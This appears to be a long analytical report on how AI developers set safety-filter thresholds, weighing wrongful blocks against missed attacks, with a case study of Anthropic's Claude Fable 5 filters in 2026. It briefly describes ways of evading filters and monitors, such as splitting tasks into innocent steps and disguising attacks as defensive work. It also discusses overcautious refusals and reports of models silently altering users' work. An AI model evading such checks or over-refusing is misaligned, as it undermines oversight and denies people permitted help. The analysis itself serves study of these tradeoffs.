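The benefit to honest users is less certain. AI graders scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, and the improvements on benign and dual-use prompts were small, though statistically significant. The largest improvement in the controlled experiment, more than a full point, was on malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1 and safety advice that doesn't help with the task scores 2, so a model can gain a point by refusing more informatively.

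Some honest users may be worse off. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the technically worded fireworks question that o3 had answered. Instead, it referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. A licensed professional might find that adequate or consider it a refusal.

Partial answers also work poorly for tasks that need exact detail. A general overview of malware is of little use to a security team that needs to know what a specific file did on its network.

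*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests get refused. This could make each wrongful refusal less harmful, but it doesn't reduce the number of them.

### Looser thresholds for verified users

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions have caused friction for people working in good faith, because attackers and defenders can send the same request. Anthropic has a similar difficulty with its strongest hacking models, which it gives selected organisations early access to through Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that no developer the company knew of had safeguards robust enough to release such models generally.

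Verifying users gives the developer information that the prompt can't. Suppose one in 10,000 requests from ordinary users is harmful, but only one in a million from verified users. If a particular request from an ordinary user has a 5% chance of being harmful, the same text from a verified user has about a 0.05% chance. A filter set to block above 0.1% should block the ordinary user's request and allow the same request from the verified user.

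The calculation holds only if few attackers get into the verified group. Attackers have a strong reason to apply under false names or steal an approved account, and one who succeeds gets more help than before. The developer should estimate the base rate separately for each group and monitor whether it rises.

OpenAI opened its programme on 5 February 2026, the day it announced GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could apply for access for whole teams, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation. Vaughan writes that by April OpenAI was offering vetted researchers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security tasks.

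Later rules are more specific. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for the Daybreak Blue level covers only a named person or service, project, model and product. Daybreak Red, which gives access to specialist models, requires separate approval.

In October 2026 Anthropic combined its verification scheme with Project Glasswing and divided the result into three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Defense Access covers incident investigation, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks. Specialized Access lets a small group of organisations test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

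Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under these settings on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges.

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

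The tiers clearly work differently. The model failed 16 times under Red Team Access, so it fails some tasks even when nothing blocks it. If its 34 successes there are a fair measure of what it can do, Defense Access stops about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. That estimate is rough, because all four successes under Defense Access could have come from one challenge that the filter failed to recognise.

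These results don't measure wrongful blocks. The benchmark consists of offensive tasks, which Defense Access is supposed to block, so the 46 blocks out of 50 could all be correct. Anthropic would have to run ordinary defensive work under each tier and count the blocks to find out whether a hospital's security team can now analyse malware without interruption.

Defense Access offers verified users fewer blocks on incident response and malware analysis, which Fable 5's general filter was already meant to allow for everyone. This suggests that the filter was still blocking some of that work. A trusted access programme can make such a fault easier to ignore, because the people most likely to complain are no longer subject to the general filter.

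Verification also delays honest applicants and excludes some of them. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, while Red Team reviews may take a few weeks. A company that first applies during a break-in will probably not get access in time. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* invites independent researchers and open-source maintainers to apply for Defense Access, but individual researchers can't get the Red Team tier.

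techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a software engineer, gives an angry account of the process from the user's side. Claude Code found a security flaw in a product he was working on, and its safeguards then stopped the work. He objected to waiting several business days for approval, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped to fix it.

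This is only one man's account, but Anthropic told Help Net Security that its general models can still find vulnerabilities in code the user owns and patch known ones. If he described his work accurately, much of it should not have required approval. He also wanted to adapt published attack code to test his own service, which is closer to the exploit development that Anthropic deliberately restricts.

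Users of OpenAI's products have raised similar objections. In the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, one user complained about having to provide government identification and a video selfie despite paying $2,400 a year. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan mentions reports of waits lasting weeks and one case in which a false flag blocked verification itself.

Data retention is harder to waive than the other requirements because the developer uses the retained data to detect misuse by people it has approved. Under an earlier version of the programme, Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* suggested that companies with a no-retention agreement set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Anthropic has since planned a system that lets eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI instead adds checks that can block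 single requests from customers whose data it doesn't keep.

A developer can also change how many people a trigger affects. On OpenAI's API, enough suspicious activity can lead to a loss of access to the cybersecurity models for up to seven days, unless the customer appeals successfully. If the customer has given each of its users an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. For a customer with 5,000 users, a seven-day suspension over one person's false positive would then remove 35,000 user-days of access instead of seven. Identifiers would prevent nearly all of that loss without any change to the threshold.

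### Monitoring after the answer

If a developer can stop an attacker after he gets an answer but before he does harm, a miss is less serious and the threshold can be looser. Suppose a miss is as harmful as 1,500 wrongful blocks. Threshold B is then better than A, because it wrongly blocks only 1,286 more benign requests for each extra attacker it catches. If monitoring stops 30% of the missed attackers in time, the average harm of a miss falls to that of 1,050 wrongful blocks, and A becomes the better choice.

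Since June 2026, Anthropic has used a new form of monitoring in which Claude writes a short assessment of the conversation after giving an answer. The user doesn't see this "self-assessment", which Business Today reports can record the type of potential harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. The assessment marks conversations for further investigation but can't block anything. It covers a large share of Claude's traffic on models from Fable 5 onwards.

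On Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a slower, more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Business Today also reports a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% catch rate is measured against another classifier, which can also be wrong. As with Clio, the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both systems make. If the expensive classifier wrongly flags a chemistry lesson and Claude doesn't, Claude's correct judgement counts as a miss.

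A 1% false positive rate, the same as threshold B's, would mean about 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations. False alarms do less harm in monitoring than in blocking, because the honest users have already received their answers. But a person or an automated system has to review the flagged conversations, and Anthropic may keep them for investigation, so these users lose privacy instead of an answer.

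Monitoring suits attacks that take many conversations. If it has an independent 78% chance of catching each harmful conversation, it will catch at least one of three about 99% of the time. It does not stop an attacker who needs only one answer and uses it within the hour. Anthropic also acknowledges that the system may miss people who deliberately try to get round its safeguards. A jailbreak that misleads Claude about a request might well distort its assessment too.

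### Two reversals in Codex

In February 2026, some Codex users noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and seemed different. One of them turned on detailed logging, found that GPT-5.2 was answering, and posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026). The log is dated 12 February, a week after GPT-5.3-Codex launched. In the same thread, a user who had already verified their identity complained of being rerouted. Some users blamed a bug that had wrongly flagged accounts for cyber abuse and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed.

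OpenAI's documentation confirms the rerouting and acknowledges some mistaken flags, but it doesn't mention a bug, so it's uncertain how many people were affected and how long the fix took. At the time, only a test version of the command-line tool notified users of rerouting. Other users had to check a log to discover the mistake, which probably reduced the number of reports OpenAI received. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* relays a plan to add notices to every version of Codex.

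If the cause was a bug, changing the threshold might not have helped. Verification was also an unsatisfactory remedy, since people had to prove their identity because of a fault in OpenAI's system.

The better-documented reversal involved Guardian, the AI reviewer that approves actions by OpenAI's Codex. According to Vaughan, version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line tool, released on 9 July, changed Guardian's instructions, and the reviewer then began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. Version 0.144.2 restored the old behaviour on 13 July.

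The release note Vaughan quotes attributes the rollback to "a prompting regression", meaning that new instructions had made the reviewer worse. The description of what the reviewer wrongly blocked comes from Vaughan, not from the quoted note. It is plausible, because OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists sending private data to untrusted destinations among the actions the reviewer should stop, and uploading private code to a server looks similar.

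OpenAI could correct the problem quickly, in four days, because the old version was still available. But it restored the previous policy, request format and tool behaviour all at once, so the rollback alone can't show which of them had caused the problem.

### Meta's looser moderation

Meta loosened its automatic moderation in 2025 and published results for both kinds of error. On 7 January it announced that it would require much higher confidence before its systems removed a post from Facebook or Instagram. It would focus automatic detection on illegal content and serious violations such as terrorism and fraud, and wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations. Meta thought 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

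In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. It also gave the *prevalence* of harmful content on Facebook, the estimated share of all content views that went to violating content.

| Measure | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement mistakes, United States | – | about 50% lower |
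| Bullying and harassment, share of views | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, share of views | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% |

Meta called the increases small. They were small in absolute terms, but the share of views containing violent and graphic content rose by roughly 30% to 50%. That is 200,000 to 300,000 more such views per billion.

Prevalence is more informative than a count of removals because it includes harmful posts that the filter missed. Meta estimates it by sampling what people see, which it can do because the posts are still there to check. But prevalence doesn't measure how the posts affected the people who saw them.

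The figures don't show whether the change was worthwhile. Meta reported the fall in mistakes as a percentage without the underlying number, so nobody outside the company can work out how many mistakes it avoided for each additional view of harmful content. The figure for mistakes covers the United States, while the prevalence figures cover all of Facebook. Mistakes also fell partly because Meta removed fewer posts, which left fewer removals to get wrong.

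It is also unclear how much of the increase in harmful content came from the looser rules. Meta attributed it to a surge in sharing in March and, for violent content, partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Without a comparison group under the old rules, the two causes are hard to separate. Meta had also relaxed its hateful conduct policy in January, so some posts that had counted as violations no longer did. A before-and-after comparison for hate speech would therefore reflect the new definition as well as the new thresholds.

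### Checking a revision

A developer should write down what would count as success or failure before making the change. Otherwise it is easy to find some figure that improved. Moving from B to A is expected to prevent about 9,000 wrongful blocks per million requests. If a miss is as harmful as 1,000 wrongful blocks, the developer could plan to go back to B when more than 9 harmful requests per million are newly answered, because the harm would then exceed the benefit.

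Such limits are unreliable in small samples because of chance. If the true average is 7, the count will exceed 9 in about 17% of periods, and the developer will return to B unnecessarily. Over four million requests, the chance of exceeding the equivalent limit of 36 is only about 6%. Checking the count every day and stopping at the first bad figure makes false alarms more likely again, so the developer should also set the timing of the checks in advance. The developer should stop immediately if the model has helped someone with a pathogen even once, whatever the average.

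The developer then measures both kinds of error on examples that were not used to train the classifier or choose the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a test in which a classifier for nuclear weapons questions caught 94.8% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Reporting both errors was good practice, but Anthropic had used the same list of artificial prompts to train and test the classifier, so the results may not hold for new prompts. Zero false positives may also mean little if the list was short.

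Real traffic can have unreliable labels and too few dangerous actions to test on. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on actions that OpenAI staff had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. But they say users sometimes approve commands without understanding them, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials. For dangerous actions, they relied partly on artificial examples because real ones were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of those in which an agent went too far on its own. It denied 99.3% of selected prompt injections, but 90.2% when the test included deleting and tampering with data. The team thought many of the extra misses were not serious enough to deny.

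When the classifier has changed, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same requests and read the cases where the results differ. Two versions with the same catch rate may miss different requests, and the new version's misses could be more serious.

Adversarial testing should also use new attacks, because old ones target the old filter's weaknesses. If the developer retrained the classifier on harmless security work, testers should try disguising attacks as such work, and they should try splitting a task into innocent-looking steps, as Fable 5.1's outside testers did. They also need accounts at each level of trusted access. In OpenAI's tests of its reviewer, people or other AI systems sometimes misled it into approving commands, and the company released the reviewer with a warning that it does not guarantee security.

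The last step is to release the change in stages. The developer can run it silently first, then try it on staff, then on a small share of customers, and then on everyone. OpenAI used its reviewer internally before offering it to customers, and by the end of April 2026 the reviewer handled most of the company's own use of the Codex desktop app. However, staff are not typical customers. The system also needs to go through the same stages again after every later change. If Vaughan's account of the July fault is right, replaying a few hundred ordinary code uploads would probably have exposed it before release.

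When a looser threshold is first rolled out to a small group, its benefits appear long before its harms. Suppose the service in the invented example moves 1% of its customers from B to A, and they send 10,000 requests. The number of benign requests blocked should fall from about 100 to about 10, which is easy to see. But only about 90 requests would be newly answered, and there is only about a 7% chance that any of them is harmful. A clean result at this stage shows that the new threshold works as intended for honest users but provides almost no evidence about attackers, so the developer has to keep counting harmful requests well after the change has reached everyone.

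## Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026: a threshold tightened and then narrowed

Anthropic changed the filters around Claude Fable 5 four times in the twelve weeks after its launch, twice under outside pressure. It explained each change publicly, which makes this the best-documented case so far of a developer setting a very strict filter and then narrowing it, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

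### 9 June: launch with biology blocked

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of such a model.

Anthropic's evidence about biological and chemical risk at launch came partly from small exercises. In one, seven chemists had access to the model and three had only the internet. In another, five teams of three people used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons, but that it could not replace most world-class specialists. It called this judgement "much less clear" than those for its earlier models.

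Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because, it later said, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This was a reasonable choice if the alternative was no release.

The wide filter could not restrict someone who stole the model, a limit Anthropic acknowledged. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered biology capabilities, for example by theft. The filter therefore mainly protected against people who had to use the product as ordinary customers.

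At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the unaffiliated test of 120 exam questions, gives a very different impression.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
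| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which senses detect chemicals.

Both figures can be true because the blocks cluster by subject. If 4% of sessions involve biology, chemistry or medicine, and the filter triggers in 90% of those and 0.5% of the rest, it triggers in about 4.1% of all sessions.

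The test used too few questions to estimate the block rate for any one subject precisely. A subject with all 15 questions blocked could still have a true block rate of about 80%. The tester concluded that the filter blocked school biology more than virology, but if it blocked the two equally often, a gap that large would still occur about 10% of the time. The questions were also the first 15 listed for each subject in a public collection, not a random sample. The evidence of a difference between groups of subjects is much stronger, since the filter blocked 43 of the 60 questions on biology, chemistry and medicine and none of the other 60.

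A filter that blocks textbook genetics about as often as virology works more like a ban on a subject than a cutoff between safe and dangerous requests. Such a ban is quick to build and hard to evade. Anthropic said it had prioritized the classifiers' coverage and robustness to launch sooner, and would improve their precision later.

How much a wrongful block harmed the user depended on the product. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so a student whose question fell back to it would have lost little. Programmers using the API got no answer unless they had set up a fallback. The Batch reports that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, but the quiz tester, who ran Claude Code from a script, got error messages instead. The tester warned that one such error could halt a larger automated job.

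Automatic switching also complicated independent testing. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

### 10 and 11 June: the hidden limits

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that, unlike the biology and cybersecurity filters, did not show users when it triggered. It limited the model's help with tasks such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic was concerned that the model would otherwise help other companies build powerful AI systems without comparable protections.

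Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card on how the limits worked. Fable 5 would still answer, but the system would weaken the answer, for example by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

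Together, these two figures suggest that a few customers would be heavily affected. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. If they sent ten times as much traffic as the average customer, the share would be 3%.

The protest began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes objections from open-model researchers and from safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy lent credibility to the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argued that Anthropic's filters had often caught harmless requests, so researchers had reason to expect the hidden limits to apply more broadly than the company said.

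Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI, and revised the system card the next day. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible filter has to be robust because people can probe it, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and have very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden filter "the wrong tradeoff".

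The technical part of this argument is sound. Attackers who can't tell when a filter has triggered will struggle to work out how to avoid it, so the developer needs less of a safety margin. But the argument is based on the number of false positives, not on how much harm each one does. Like a user who isn't told about a fallback, a researcher may trust a deliberately weakened answer and never report it. She may also publish a comparison that understates what Fable 5 can do.

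Making the filter visible probably increased the number of wrongful blocks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. A higher false positive rate seems to have been worth accepting, because each mistake became much easier to notice and work around. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

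### 12 June to 1 July: suspension and return

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

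The government acted after learning that the Amazon researchers had reported a bypass. The industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, and officials had little time to investigate this one. Anthropic objected at once. Its statement, summarised in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), called the order a misunderstanding and warned that the same standard would essentially halt new model releases across the industry.

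Anthropic's later tests supported its objection. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small model Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, although the company didn't say how much more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

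The new classifier looks stricter than it needed to be to protect against attackers. If weaker models can find the same flaws, blocking Fable 5 from finding them prevents almost no harm. The blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that could find the flaws, although its own safeguards may have stopped some requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier could add little protection.

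The other side also has a reasonable case, because Anthropic tested the other models only on the flaws in one report. The same technique might have led Fable 5 to different flaws that weaker models would miss, and Anthropic had restricted the model because of this ability. The company says the technique exposed no such ability, but one report can't rule it out.

The new classifier is easier to justify if the government would not have lifted the controls without it. The order of events suggests this but doesn't prove it. Suppose the service handles a million requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1% of them. The 19-day suspension would have prevented 19 million answers, and the extra blocks would take more than five years to prevent as many. On those figures, accepting the stricter classifier was clearly better than staying offline.

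That justification covers bringing the model back, but not keeping the stricter classifier indefinitely. In mid-July, about two weeks after the new classifier went live, Anthropic's models blocked much of Hugging Face's forensic work. Nobody has shown that the new classifier caused those blocks, and the older one might have blocked the work too. But a classifier that flags more ordinary technical work can be expected to cause this kind of harm.

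### 7 August: new rules for biology

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's rules to exempt specific harmless uses. It asked internal and external experts to comment, then retrained the classifier on examples that reflected the new rules. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks when people asked about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and expected Claude to help doctors and nurses more. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional drug researchers gained little.

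The fallback model had also changed from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5, so a biology question that the filter still blocked in August probably got a better answer than it would have in June. A count of fallbacks doesn't measure this improvement.

Anthropic has described the size of the change in two ways. In August it said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its testing. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the filters triggered 85% less often on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions agree only if elementary questions caused nearly all the fallbacks in Anthropic's tests. If elementary questions had caused 800 of every 1,000 fallbacks and professional questions the other 200, for example, cutting the elementary ones by 85% would leave 120 of them and all 200 professional ones, a total reduction of 68%.

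That is possible, since far more people ask about their symptoms than about molecular design. If so, most of the questions the launch filter blocked would have been almost useless to an attacker.

Outsiders can easily check the claim by repeating the quiz test. If the filter now blocks school biology 85% less often, it should block about 2 of the same 15 questions instead of all of them, a difference large enough to detect even in a sample that small. The test could not show whether the filter had begun to let dangerous requests through.

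Anthropic said it had verified that the retrained classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no catch rate for either version. If the retrained classifier catches as many harmful requests as the old one, most of the blocks it removed had not prevented any harm. That wouldn't prove the June threshold was wrong, because the better classifier didn't exist in June.

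A stronger criticism is that the most obvious mistakes were predictable. Anthropic could have collected a few thousand school biology questions before launch and trained the classifier to allow them. Whether this would have been safe depends on how easily an attacker could disguise a dangerous request as homework, and working that out presumably took up part of the extra weeks.

### 1 September: vulnerability research allowed

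With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also narrowed the cybersecurity filter. In the summary of its announcement, Anthropic says the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". In the detailed section, it gives a different measure, about 60% fewer interventions per session for the average Claude Code user than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5.

Not every intervention is a mistake, and part of the fall in interventions came from a change of policy, because Anthropic now allowed people to use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities. In an invented example, the old filter intervenes 100 times, 40 of them on searches for vulnerabilities, and the new filter intervenes 40 times, never on such searches. Total interventions fall by 60%, but interventions on everything else fall from 60 to 40, or by a third, and only this smaller fall reflects an improvement in the classifier.

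The 60% cut may be measured from a raised baseline, because the July classifier had increased the number of harmless requests blocked. If the classifier raised interventions by half and the cut is measured from the July level, interventions in September were 40% below their level at launch.

In June, the government suspended Fable 5 after a report that someone had got it to find vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic offered the same kind of work to everyone, though Fable 5.1 still sent exploit writing, penetration testing and scans of compiled programs to the Opus models. Anthropic explained the change by saying that finding vulnerabilities improves software security, which was also true in June. The July tightening may have been unnecessary, or other models may have caught up in the meantime and made the restriction pointless.

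The filters also affected tests unrelated to hacking. In a benchmark of ordinary computer use, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on tasks where the filters intervened. Anthropic says this probably lowered both models' results. Published scores for a filtered model therefore reflect both its ability and how often its filters interrupt it.

### November: the hidden limits return as a suspicion

In November, some users again accused Anthropic of sabotaging their work, especially in machine learning. Anthropic replied that it had removed the undisclosed research safeguards from the original Fable 5 in June, and it attributed some of the recent reports to the model being overcautious (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*).

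By then Anthropic had found another way to limit help with AI development. During training, it held back Fable 5.2's progress in some of the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development, according to the model's announcement, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026). In those areas Fable 5.2 performed at about the level of Opus 5.5. Anthropic said it did not alter these abilities while the model was in use, and that a small set of topics still caused a visible fallback, now to Opus 5.

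This is more open than the June policy, because Anthropic announced it with the model. It is also harder to adjust than a threshold. If the model never fully learned a skill, there is no record of blocked requests, and the developer can't restore the skill for a verified researcher by changing a setting. Anthropic's announcement said that Mythos 5.2, the version for approved users, is at the same level in those areas.

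Breunig had seen no full records or repeatable experiments that would support the claims of sabotage. He thinks many of the problems come from models that make decisions without asking. In his own experiments, Claude silently changed several variables at once, and he had similar trouble with other companies' models. Telling Claude to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem.

A user who gets a poor answer about machine learning can't tell from the answer whether the cause is an ordinary mistake, an overcautious model or the limit that Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2. Breunig says that people who work closely with AI lost trust in Anthropic because of the hidden limits. The loss lasted at least five months, although the company abandoned the policy within two days. The estimate that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic didn't measure this loss of trust.

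### Anthropic's measures of its own success

Anthropic chose what to measure and did most of the measuring. It gave figures for one kind of error when it tightened the filters and for the other when it loosened them.

| Change | Wrongful blocks | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July, tighter | More frequent, no figure | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August, looser | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | No figure |
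| 1 September, looser | Cyber interventions per session down about 60% | No critical bypass found, and a top score on a test too easy to show a difference |

Anthropic may have had a good reason not to publish an exact catch rate, since it could help attackers judge how often to retry. But without comparable figures before and after each change, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic improved its classifiers or accepted more risk. Suppose the August classifier caught 90% of harmful biology requests where the old one had caught 99%. Harmful requests would get through ten times as often, but the 85% figure would be the same.

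The number of fallbacks is a proxy. It can fall because the classifier misses more, because the company has redefined what it allows, or because frustrated biologists have left. Comparing the two classifiers on the same set of requests would rule out the last explanation.

A government laboratory that tested each new filter could publish how much both error rates changed without publishing the prompts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already tested the July safeguards, so it would mostly need to decide to release the results. Anthropic has promised government partners early access to its models and safeguards, including new ones it builds in response to a bypass.

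### Unequal penalties for the two errors

The speed of the response in these three cases depended more on who was angry than on how many people the filter had affected. One publicised bypass led to Fable 5 being withdrawn from every customer within three days of its launch. Two months of blocked school biology questions drew complaints but no comparable penalty. Anthropic also hid a filter expected to affect 0.03% of traffic, then reversed that decision in about a day.

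A developer that expects to be treated this way has a reason to over-tighten. Suppose a stricter threshold stops no attacks but reduces the chance of another 19-day suspension in the next year by one percentage point. At a million requests a day, this saves an average of 190,000 answers a year. Even if the threshold wrongly blocked 500 more requests a day, or 182,500 a year, the developer would still answer more requests on average. Customers would lose those 182,500 answers to protect against the government's reaction, with no reduction in the danger from attackers.

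A miss should carry a heavier penalty than a wrongful block, since it can do far more harm. A government that waits for proof of harm before acting on a dangerous model may wait too long. But the penalty in June was the same as it might have been for a serious bypass, even though the published evidence pointed to a minor one. Officials may have had information they did not release.

Wrongful blocks do hurt the developer, but slowly, as customers complain, try other models and sometimes leave. Anthropic presented the September changes partly as a response to customer feedback on its safeguards, so this pressure seems to have had some effect. It helps large groups of paying customers more than it helps people who rarely need the model but need it urgently.

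Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting a common scale for rating bypasses, which could make the official response more proportionate. Anthropic proposes scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the bypass reported in June would score low on the first criterion. None of the four criteria covers how many honest requests a fix would block, so a company could follow the scale exactly and still over-tighten its filter.
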